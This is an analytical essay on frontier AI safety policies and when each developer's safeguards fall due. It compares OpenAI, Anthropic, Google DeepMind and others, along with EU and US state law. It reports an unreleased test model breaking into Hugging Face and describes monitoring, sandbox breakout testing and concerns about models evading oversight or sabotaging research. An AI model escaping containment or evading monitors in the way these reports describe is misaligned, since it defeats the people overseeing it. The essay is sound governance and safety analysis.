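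OpenAI specifies its security requirements for High models fairly well. They include strong authentication, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. For misuse and misalignment, it gives only examples of safeguards and warns readers not to treat them as a checklist. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and doesn't need the group's agreement. In practice, then, a safeguard is ready when OpenAI's leaders accept the remaining risk, though the board can reverse their decision.

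OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but a safeguard specified in advance may still not be the one required when the deadline comes.

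The 2025 framework did not specify safeguards or controls for Critical models. In all three domains, it required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified ones that would meet a Critical standard. On its own, this rule would let development resume as soon as OpenAI had written the standard down. But another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so OpenAI needs both a written standard and working safeguards.

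OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, two weeks before it rated Astra Critical. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company thought the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

The rewritten framework does not seem to have appeared by early December. OpenAI did address the safeguards that critical capabilities require when it announced Astra's rating, so the cybersecurity standard was at least partly defined. But an announcement about one model is a weaker commitment than a general standard, and safeguard teams working on biology or self-improvement would still have to guess what a Critical model needs.

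### Earlier deadlines outside the framework

While the rewrite was pending, OpenAI separately announced several earlier deadlines. The first came after an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing in July broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, as its chief scientist told reporters, it had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as Sol, one of its existing models. The monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin adds that the monitors have also covered all of Astra's tool use since 7 August.

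On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a recurring deadline during training. The company thinks it should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would amount to a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify it.

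By 18 November, OpenAI had a fuller system. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes on virtual machines, in a computing cluster cut off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

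These rules have an advantage over the High and Critical levels because OpenAI doesn't need to detect a threshold before they apply. If every frontier model trains without internet access, that protection stays in place even if a test underestimates one of them, so the detection delay in the earlier formula doesn't matter for that safeguard. A rule tied to Sol's capability still needs some measurement, but comparing two models is easier than deciding whether one could cause a catastrophe.

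The November system is probably the strictest timetable any developer has described publicly, but it is more a description of OpenAI's current practice than a commitment about the next model, and OpenAI can change a practice more easily than a framework. OpenAI also writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions at each stage, so a model can pass the required review without the group's involvement.

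### How Anthropic's deadline changed

Anthropic has considerably changed when safeguards for automated research must be ready from one version of its policy to another. Version 2.2, from May 2025, had two capability levels. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had found and reduced the most immediate risks from misaligned models. If AI dramatically accelerated progress, Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states. Each level's safeguards were due when a model reached it, but Anthropic could use stopgaps if it couldn't comply at once.

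The old version specified the security Anthropic needed at each level. The 2026 policy includes both the company's own plans and recommendations for the whole industry, so readers also have to check which of these a measure is. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes version 3 as abandoning the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk.

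In November 2026, months after the change, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI research automation. A comparable announcement under version 2.2 would probably have made security against states due immediately, and no developer is known to have that. The new policy set no such deadline for Anthropic acting alone. The two versions define acceleration differently, so the old level might not have applied on exactly the same day.

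Anthropic has controls that apply before release. Its August Risk Report describes a review before internal deployment, monitoring during training, and classifiers that can block a model's actions while employees use it. The company has since moved some requirements even earlier. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic raised the safety and security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. Before using major algorithmic advances in training, it also checks whether they are safe and whether it can still monitor the resulting models.

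The last of these deadlines is unusual because it applies to a research idea, before any model exists. It suits dangers such as a training method that makes a model's reasoning unreadable, because a developer that finds the problem after training has already paid for the model and will be tempted to use it.

Anthropic's 14-day wait also restricts a particular internal use, having a new model work on its successors. Two weeks is enough to run tests, find out that a safeguard is missing and perhaps tighten a classifier, but rarely enough to build a new safeguard. The ASL-3 safeguards took seven to 20 months.

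### Google DeepMind and the other developers

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a deadline aimed more directly at automated research, with two relevant levels. At the lower level, AI has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and Google recommends security at about SL3. At the higher level, a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost, and Google recommends about SL4. Google also committed to reviewing a safety case before external release or large-scale internal use of a model that reaches either level.

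The internal review is the most useful part, because it comes before a model starts doing research on a large scale. The security levels look low compared with the draft SL5 standard, which treats a company approaching full automation as a main reason for going beyond SL4. The levels also specify a class of attacker the developer should be able to stop, but not which controls would do it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies of twelve companies, distinguishes conditions for halting release from conditions for halting development. Most of the remaining large developers were clearer about release than about development. In its 2025 framework, Meta planned to withhold a model it judged High risk and to stop developing one it judged Critical. Microsoft said it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently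 reduce. xAI set numerical limits for deployment, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted requests about weapons. Amazon had a threshold for automated AI research but tied its safeguards to deployment. Neither Meta nor xAI had such a threshold.

| Company and level | When safeguards are due | What is due | How far specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Development and release | Security during development, misuse safeguards by release | Security practices listed, misuse safeguards as examples |
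| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | Development, large-scale internal use and release | Security, misalignment safeguards, misuse safeguards | Security practices listed, the others as examples |
| OpenAI, High in self-improvement | Development | Security | Practices listed |
| OpenAI, Critical in any domain | Development | Security and other safeguards | Not in the 2025 framework, addressed for Astra in cybersecurity |
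| Anthropic (2025), dramatic acceleration of AI progress | When a model reaches the level | At least ASL-4 security | Type of attacker only |
| Anthropic (2026), AI research automation | No unilateral deadline for the industry-wide measures | Company plans and industry recommendations, listed separately | Varies by measure |
| Google DeepMind (2025), AI research levels | Large-scale internal use and release | Safety case, with SL3 or SL4 security recommended | Type of attacker only |
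| Meta (2025), High and Critical | Release for High, development for Critical | Measures that reduce the risk | Chosen for each model |
| Amazon (2025), all thresholds | Release | Appropriate safeguards | Mostly in general terms |

### Why release is too late for automated research

A release deadline can even lengthen the period of risk inside a company. Suppose the invented developer, whose tests detected the threshold on 1 June and whose filter was ready on 1 October, obeys its policy and delays release from 1 July to 1 October. There is then no shortfall under the policy. But if employees have been using the model since 1 June, the model has spent four months writing code and running experiments under whatever internal protections existed.

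Those months may matter most. Even at the illustrative baseline pace, effective compute roughly doubles in four months. At the pace OpenAI uses to define Critical self-improvement, a company could develop about four generations of models in that time. The model could have helped build all of them before its own safeguards were due. If the company decided never to release the model, those safeguards would never be due.

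Internal users also tend to give a model more access than customers do. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's November post, notes that employees can connect models to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, and that this raises the risk. An AI research agent may also need to alter the code that trains the next model, which a customer's chatbot usually can't do.

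The clearest real case is the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing of an unreleased model, so even perfect compliance with a release deadline would not have prevented it. A rule for internal deployment might not have covered it either, if the company counted testing as part of research. The protections that could have helped, such as isolation and monitoring, had to be working before the test began.

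There are good reasons not to restrict internal use too strictly. Engineers need access to a model to find out what it can do and test safeguards against it. Models also speed up some security work, as Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks did, so banning internal use could delay the next safeguard. A developer that treats every experiment as a deployment will also do a lot of paperwork for models that pose no serious risk.

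This is a reason to widen access in steps, not to leave internal use without a deadline for safeguards. A small team can test the model in an isolated environment while others finish the protections needed for wider staff use. OpenAI's three stages and Google's review before large-scale internal use both follow this pattern.

Much then depends on what counts as "large-scale", which OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't define. If it means access for many employees, one researcher could run a thousand agents without that counting as large-scale, and so could a company that has only a handful of human users but hands most of its research to AI. For automated research, it would make more sense to measure the number of agents, the computing power they use and the systems they can change.

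### The EU's duty to forecast

Of the legal instruments discussed here, only the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice explicitly calls for developers to forecast danger levels. The code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it in full, and xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

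Under that chapter, a developer has to define tiers of risk and describe the protections it would need at each one. It also has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer can draw on forecasts made with other companies. It has to explain its assumptions and how uncertain it is.

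This is close to what a safeguard team needs. If a company estimates a 50 percent chance of reaching the next tier within nine months, and its filter takes nine months to build, then waiting even a month to start makes the filter more likely than not to be late. The code doesn't require the company to start immediately, but it makes it harder to claim later that nobody had thought about the timing.

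OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public response to the code and to California's law. It defines three tiers for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, and calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory. It doesn't estimate when OpenAI will exceed any tier, and it discusses protections in general terms, without a separate set for each tier. The document summarizes the framework OpenAI uses for the EU. The full version may include both an estimate and protections for each tier, but outsiders can't check or learn from a forecast that hasn't been published.

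A public estimate would soon have been tested. According to its announcement, OpenAI published the document on 28 May 2026, when its models were High in cybersecurity. Astra reached Critical 96 days later, on 1 September, and the third cyber tier has almost the same definition as Critical. An estimate of three to six months would have looked very accurate, while an estimate of two years would have shown that OpenAI had based its preparations on a poor forecast.

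Astra has now reached the third tier, and OpenAI's public document has no fourth. The code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so OpenAI presumably needs to define a new one for cyberattacks. Otherwise it has no further tier to forecast, even though scores on its cyber tests have continued to rise.

OpenAI comes closest to a forecast in the public document when it promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. These conditions could serve as an early warning if they were specific, such as a certain score on a test, but without dates a team couldn't use them to decide when to start preparing safeguards.

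The code also sets deadlines for the safeguards themselves. Security must be adequate throughout a model's life, including training. A developer may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable, and it must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the EU market. OpenAI commits to withholding a model whose remaining risk is too high. It is less definite about earlier stages, saying that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use".

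OpenAI will also decide at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and sooner if it has reason to think a model's risk has materially changed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and at that pace two more generations could arrive before a scheduled review.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This makes the EU rules the strongest in force, though regulators have had little time to show how they will interpret phrases such as "acceptable risk".

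### American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing their thresholds, their safeguards and how they secure unreleased weights. They must also explain how they review safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Extensive internal use is therefore a decision point under the law, but each developer chooses what must be ready by then.

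The law's fixed deadlines mostly concern documents. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model, and it has 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework. Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law doesn't require a forecast of the next danger level. At the pace OpenAI defines as Critical, about three generations of models could pass between quarterly summaries.

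SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to be careful about which promises they put in the framework they use to comply. OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework* satisfies the law, and it keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further. The Preparedness Framework contains the rule that Critical models need safeguards during development. The governance framework applies to models OpenAI has released. It applies to internal models only "in some cases", for risks from models evading oversight.

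Anthropic has made a similar division between its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53, and its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi criticises the company for in effect submitting one document to satisfy the law and keeping another for real use. Calvin argues more specifically that the compliance document has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

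A company can defend splitting its commitments between two documents. If every ambitious goal became legally binding, developers would probably publish fewer of them, and they would find it harder to correct a mistaken rule. But the split gives the public the least legal protection where timing matters most, because the earlier deadlines are in the document that a company can rewrite, while California can most easily enforce the one with more modest commitments.

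New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. It will require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports are useful to other developers, but they are filed after a safeguard has failed.

| Rule | What must be ready | What the developer must publish or report | Forecast of the next level | Enforceable in December 2026? |
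|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Adequate security throughout, acceptable risk before proceeding | Reports to the EU's AI Office, public summaries where needed | Yes, under the code: when a model will exceed the highest tier already reached | Yes, through the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Framework, report at release, summaries of internal risk | No | Yes |
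| New York's RAISE Act | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No | No, from January 2027 |

### Proposals for earlier legal deadlines

In mid-October, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had yet to pass a federal AI safety law. The draft bill Anthropic was circulating would let the government seek a court order against a model's release or use if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. That test is poorly suited to safeguards with long lead times, because by the time a regulator can show that harm is imminent, it is too late to start building them.

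The next month, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed five principles for legislation, beginning with mandatory risk assessments. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and regulators could block either step, according to Mathur. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the proposal also includes a wait of 60 to 90 days to stop a model from advancing its own successor without human involvement. That is four to six times as long as Anthropic's own experimental wait.

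These deadlines would come at the right stages for automated research, but it would be hard to decide whether a developer had met them. thezvi supports the assessments but doubts that a law could define one that a reluctant company couldn't easily game, and asks who would judge whether it was good enough. A weak assessment finished before training might be worth less than a thorough one finished a month later.

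OpenAI's leaders made a related proposal within hours of Amodei's. They want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. OpenAI didn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits. It suggested setting them partly by how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, so a regulator relying on them couldn't independently tell when a safeguard was due.

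## Have developers committed to start safeguard work earlier?

Developers have several times committed to starting safeguard work earlier, but they have dropped most of the promises that came close to binding them. The main things left are a list of dated public goals at Anthropic and a loosely worded rule at OpenAI. Neither specifies how much earlier safeguard work must start if AI progress speeds up.

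The choice of start trigger matters most when the pace changes. Suppose a danger level is 24 months away at the current pace, and its safeguard takes nine months to build. If progress immediately doubles in speed, the level is only 12 months away. The table compares three rules the developer might have adopted beforehand.

| The developer starts work | At the old pace (level reached in month 24) | At the doubled pace (level reached in month 12) |
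|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date, in month 12 | Ready 3 months early | 9 months late |
| When its models are halfway to the level | Ready 3 months early | 3 months late |
| When it forecasts that the level is 9 months away | Ready on time | Ready on time |

When the deadline moves twelve months earlier, a fixed start date doesn't move. A start date tied to a capability trigger moves only six months earlier, because the models get halfway sooner. Only a start date based on a forecast keeps the full nine months of lead time, and only if the forecasters notice the change at once.

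A developer could also track the speed of AI progress. A rule that started safeguard work only after a speed-up would start none if the pace stayed the same, but the developer could use it to decide when to move its other start dates earlier.

### Triggers below the danger level

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had two triggers of this kind. One was the 6x buffer. The other was a promise to define the tests for ASL-4 before the company first trained an ASL-3 model, and to stay one level ahead after that. The promise covered tests and warning signs rather than safeguards, but a safeguard team can plan for a level only after someone has described it.

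Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024, saying that specific testing methods can become outdated as new research appears. It instead asked for informal forecasts of how much further training and better prompting would raise a model's scores before the next full round of tests. It called these open research questions and hoped to improve the forecasts until it could rely on them to judge risk.

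On 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to stay one level ahead, less than two months before it released its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. It said that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and that keeping the promise would therefore add unnecessary complexity. It committed instead to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

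The explanation is partly convincing. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in seven months but stayed at High in biology for more than twice as long, so a single set of levels for all dangers would fit badly. But Anthropic could have kept the promise separately for each danger, for example by defining the next biology level before any model reached the current one. The replacement also lets Anthropic start later, since it used to have to look ahead before it trained the more dangerous model and now it could wait until it was upgrading that model's safeguards.

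Anthropic defined higher thresholds before it released Claude Opus 4 and tested the model against them, which largely fulfilled its old promise. It left most of the detail about ASL-4 safeguards for a later update. The promise had never covered that detail, though a safeguard team would have needed it most.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy did add one early trigger, called a checkpoint. A model would reach it by doing a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then test the model further and "accelerate our preparation of stronger safeguards". By the time a model reached the checkpoint, the company aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard or be close to it. It also planned to specify in more detail which safeguards automated AI research would need.

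This was a sensible place for a checkpoint, because a model that can do a day's engineering by itself is probably on the way to automating research. But it was also a step back from the 2023 policy, in which similar abilities automatically triggered ASL-3. Anthropic had since decided that these abilities were not dangerous enough to justify ASL-3. The words "aim" and "close to" also made the security target a goal rather than a requirement. The July 2026 policy has no such checkpoint.

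The 2024 policy offered another way to gain preparation time without starting earlier. If a model was barely below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until ASL-3 was ready, but the policy did not require this.

OpenAI's High level for self-improvement also works as a checkpoint, and it is still in force. GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in November 2026, so the early progress OpenAI wanted on protections for Critical is now due. The framework gives no way to measure that progress. It also defines the gap between High and Critical by capability, not time, and self-improvement is the domain where progress is most likely to speed itself up, so the time left to prepare could shrink.

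Google DeepMind has used a more flexible rule. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, described early-warning tests with an alert threshold, set so that an alert should come when a model might reach a danger level before the next round of tests. The rule responds to speed, because if the pace of progress doubled and the testing schedule stayed the same, Google would have to lower the threshold. But it doesn't allow for the time a safeguard takes to prepare. If tests were three months apart, an alert might come only three months before the danger level, which is too late for a safeguard that takes seven months.

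### Forecasts at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came closest to setting a rule that adjusts fully to the speed of AI progress. The company wrote that many of the protections for models rated High or Critical, such as stronger security, "require adequate lead time to implement". It therefore planned an internal "preparedness roadmap", based on research into how dangerous capabilities grow with scale.

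Under the framework, if OpenAI expected a model to reach High, it had to strengthen its security by the time the model got there. If it expected a model to reach Critical, it needed enough protections by that point to bring the remaining risk down to High or lower. A dedicated team had to send the company's leaders and board a monthly report that included forecasts of changes in risk. OpenAI also planned to test its models whenever effective compute more than doubled, so faster progress would have meant more frequent tests.

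In an example OpenAI worked through, its team discovers a much better way of prompting a model and now projects that the next model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months, when its training ends. The team asks for a fast-track decision. OpenAI then stops training that model until it has protections that reduce the risk enough, and strengthens its security against all newly relevant attackers.

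If the pace of progress doubled, a good forecaster would move the expected date earlier, and the duty to prepare would start earlier too. But OpenAI never said how far ahead it had to forecast. In the example, the warning comes six months before the danger level. A developer whose safeguard took nine months to prepare could follow every step and still finish three months late, or have to delay training by that much.

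thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the phrase "or are forecasted to reach" and wanted to see it in more places, but also asked how OpenAI intended to make its forecasts. That was the right thing to ask. The roadmap was internal, so outsiders had no way to tell whether the company was keeping to it, or whether its forecasts were any good.

The April 2025 framework, which replaced the beta version, has a simpler rule. OpenAI will start work on the safeguards if a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", even without a formal finding. This is the only provision still in force that plainly obliges a developer to begin safeguard work before a model crosses a threshold.

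OpenAI's commitment is limited because it applies to a particular model, and a company may not know much about a model until training is well under way. If OpenAI first thinks a model is likely to reach High four months before release, a safeguard that takes nine months to build will be five months late. The framework also doesn't define "likely". Faster progress would make safeguard work start sooner, because such models would arrive sooner, but it would also leave less time between first suspecting that a model will reach High and the deadline for its safeguards.

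OpenAI kept an explicit rule that a model it expects to reach the Critical level needs additional safeguards during development. This rule could have prompted very early work, but the framework did not specify those safeguards. OpenAI had good reason to say more about them, because it wrote in the same document that its models' own limitations had kept them safe until then, and that reliable safeguards would now take "a new level of planning and coordination across the company".

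Most of OpenAI's changes in 2026 moved the deadlines for safeguards rather than the dates when work on them starts. For example, if frontier training runs became twice as frequent, so would the safety-case reviews that OpenAI proposed in September. But a review only establishes whether the safeguards are ready, and if they aren't, the team still has to finish them.

Once a company has built controls that apply to every frontier model, such as training without live internet access, it needs no trigger to use them. But these controls don't determine when to start work on protections that don't exist yet.

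### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic now relies mainly on dated goals. Since February 2026, its policy has required it to maintain a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* of ambitious but achievable goals and report whether it meets them. The goals themselves are "not hard commitments". Anthropic publishes them partly to put pressure on itself, because the work requires several departments to cooperate and can conflict with commercial priorities.

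Anthropic (2026) updated the roadmap on 19 October. The table leaves out two policy proposals that it added that day.

| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three security "moonshots" | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Finished by 8 July |
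| Plan for an isolated research environment | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | Broadly achieved, with little work on physical security |
| Prototype that checks which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Systematic checks that Claude's training and behaviour fit its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Finding jailbreaks better than outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October |
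| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of all critical AI development, analysed by AI | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Broad improvements in security | 1 July 2027 | Open, with more work added |

This is a respectable record. Anthropic finished most of the goals that had come due, usually close to the deadline. It finished one of the hardest nearly three months early, though in February it had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. Some of the other goals were easy, such as writing a report or choosing projects. Anthropic also set and graded all the goals itself.

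The first moonshot goal is unusual because it set a public start date. In February, Anthropic listed seven candidate projects and promised to begin at least one, from the list or not, by 1 April. The candidates included a small mock-up of a research environment under extreme security, a study of whether confidential computing could protect models throughout their development, and a pilot of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk jobs.

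Anthropic chose the mock-up and a project that wasn't on the list, now called inference verification. It "signs" a model's output so that the company can confirm which weights produced it. This would make it easier to catch an attacker who secretly altered a model after training, perhaps to sabotage Anthropic's research. By October, a prototype was running on the systems that serve customers, and Anthropic was signing all its internal model traffic. Signing had already revealed one rare, harmless fault.

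The mock-up is more relevant to lead times. Anthropic said it had explored the systems that would take longest to change before it could work on isolated networks. It also said it had listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce them. Starting with the slowest parts is a good way to prepare. But vetting and hardware security are also slow, and neither the confidential computing study nor the vetting pilot became a named goal. Anthropic may be working on them anyway.

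The dates are based on Anthropic's forecast that its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, by which time it expects to have met most of its goals. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to bring the dates forward if progress speeds up. The forecast has the same wording in the roadmap that Anthropic (2026) published in May as in the October version, and the goals still open in October had the same target dates as in May. In the same month, METR's central estimate was that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

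Perhaps the dates didn't need to move. A forecast of early 2027 may already have allowed for acceleration, and the January targets were only seven weeks away when Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its research threshold. But the broad security goal was still nearly eight months away. In October, Anthropic had added the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms to that goal without changing the date. The additions were sensible for a company building its own data centres, but they make the date harder to meet.

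### Triggers that measure speed

Anthropic and OpenAI both measure speed in their thresholds for automated research, but neither uses the measurement to decide when safeguard work should start. Once a model crosses Anthropic's threshold, at least one independent reviewer must examine any Risk Report on it if the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk for themselves.

The measurement also tends to come late. In 2024, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the best models had grown about 35x a year since 2018. More computing power accounted for 4.2x, better algorithms for 2.8x, and improvements made after training for 3x. It set its speed threshold at two years of progress at that rate in a single year, or roughly 1,000x (35 × 35 = 1,225).

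*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a blog post about the October 2024 policy, points out that a developer that waits to observe 1,000x growth over a year will by then be moving faster than that. For example, if the pace climbs steadily over 12 months from normal to three times normal, the average for the year is twice normal. A test based on the past year would therefore detect a doubling only when the current pace has tripled.

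According to the post, total progress can also hide how much research has accelerated. If computing power keeps growing at 4.2x a year, everything else has to improve by about 290x a year instead of the usual 8.4x for the pace of total progress to double, which is about 2.7 times the normal pace. A developer that tracked algorithms and training methods separately would therefore see a research-driven acceleration sooner, though the data would be noisy because researchers have to infer effective compute from test scores.

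Anthropic's policy allowed for projected as well as observed growth, which reduces the delay if the projections are accurate. In July 2026, Anthropic added that it "may be sensible" to have earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. Such thresholds would have been a real improvement, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have added any earlier ones before it announced, four months later, that it had met the full threshold.

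In its October roadmap, Anthropic wrote that automated research could outpace both governance and safety measures, so that "speed itself could become an important risk factor". By 15 January 2027, it plans to either publish policy options for handling the pace of development or explain why it decided not to. Any policy options would be proposals for governments, though, and may concern limits on speed rather than when to start building safeguards.

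Here are the main provisions. "Binding" means the company wrote the provision as a requirement, though it could still change its own policy.

| Provision | Start trigger | Binding or goal | Status in December 2026 | Effect if progress doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 6x buffer (2023) | Capability | Binding | Ended October 2024 | Earlier start, half the time |
| Anthropic's promise to define the next level's tests (2023) | Capability | Binding | Ended March 2025 | Earlier start, half the time |
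| Anthropic's autonomy checkpoint (2024) | Capability | Goal | Absent from the July 2026 policy | Earlier start, less time |
| OpenAI's forecast duties (2023) | Forecast | Binding | Ended April 2025 | Earlier start, if forecasters noticed |
| OpenAI's "likely to cross" rule (2025) | Forecast for one model | Binding but vague | In force, rewrite pending | Earlier start, less time |
| OpenAI's High milestone for self-improvement (2025) | Capability | Goal | In force, rewrite pending | Earlier start, less time |
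| Anthropic's roadmap (2026) | Date | Goal | In force | None |
| Anthropic's threshold for automated research (2026) | Speed or replacement of staff | Binding for outside review | In force | Starts a review, not safeguard work |

Anthropic's policies of October 2024 and July 2026, its roadmap, and OpenAI's frameworks of December 2023 and April 2025 do not specify how much earlier safeguard work must start when progress speeds up. OpenAI's former forecasting requirements could have led it to start earlier in that case, but only if its forecasters had looked far enough ahead.

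### The case against committing early

Companies can reasonably say in their defence that nobody knows far in advance which safeguards will work. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says it can't yet be very specific about the tests or protections that future models will need. It prefers to say what a developer should be able to show, for example that a well-funded group would be unlikely to steal the model.

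*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* first criticised the new ASL-3 security standard as too vague. After a discussion with other readers, the writer came to share much of the view above, concluding that tying a company to particular measures would waste resources because it isn't clear which ones deserve the most attention.

But a company can promise to start work without promising a particular design. It can commit to having a team, testing several approaches and reporting what it learns by a certain date. Anthropic did this with its moonshots. It began its isolated-network project without knowing whether such networks were practical, and had prototypes running by October. If it had waited until it knew which design would work, it would probably have learned less.

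A company can also publish non-binding plans. The same blog post praised Anthropic for sharing such plans for ASL-3 in 2024, and argued that a developer unwilling to make specific commitments should at least do the same. Outsiders can then see whether work has begun and criticise the design while it is still easy to change.

Early work may turn out to be unnecessary. According to the roadmap, Anthropic began checking samples of its training data against Claude's published principles as part of its alignment goal, but stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. The company lost some staff time but learned that it could use those people elsewhere, which seems a reasonable trade. Building a data centre that turned out to be useless would cost much more.

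Starting early usually costs much less than being late. Suppose three months of early design work on a filter costs $3 million, and being late would delay a model worth $100 million a month by three months. The early work pays for itself if it has at least a 1 percent chance of preventing the delay. Starting early is less worthwhile when it takes engineers away from a more urgent safeguard, as happened when Anthropic postponed its isolated-network project in May.

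A harder objection is that strict promises tend not to last. Anthropic removed both of its 2023 triggers, and *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* notes that the company never published a list of security measures it had promised to publish around the time of RAND's 2024 report. A modest goal that a company meets may do more good than a strict promise it rewrites just before the deadline.

One objection to relying on goals alone is that they work best for companies that already want to meet them. The blog post applies the LeCun test, named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who is sceptical of such risks. A safety policy passes if it would still be good enough when adopted by a company that doubted the dangers. Anthropic's roadmap would fail, since such a company could choose trivial goals and meet them all. Stronger rules about process could pass, but the writer thinks they would require outside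 auditors.

### What a speed-sensitive rule would need

A rule that adjusted to the pace of progress would combine a forecast with each safeguard's lead time. For example, it might require a developer to start work on a safeguard once there is at least a 20 percent chance that the developer's models will reach the danger level within the safeguard's lead time plus three months.

For a filter that takes nine months to prepare, the developer would therefore look 12 months ahead. Suppose it estimates a 10 percent chance that its models will reach the next danger level within 12 months and a 40 percent chance within 24, so it doesn't have to start yet. If progress then doubles in speed, two years of progress fit into one, and the chance of reaching the level within 12 months rises to 40 percent. Under the same rule, the developer now has to start at once.

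A developer that waited for a 50 percent chance of crossing within the lead time, rather than 20 percent, would be late about half the time, even if its forecasts were perfectly calibrated. A lower threshold means more false alarms. One compromise is to begin low-effort work, such as comparing designs and talking to suppliers, at 10 percent and to start building at 20 percent.

The three extra months protect against a speed-up that comes after work has begun. If the level really is 12 months away and progress becomes a third faster, the remaining time shrinks to nine months, exactly enough for the filter. Any greater acceleration makes the filter late:

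largest speed-up the margin can absorb = (lead time + margin) ÷ lead time = 12 ÷ 9 = 1.33

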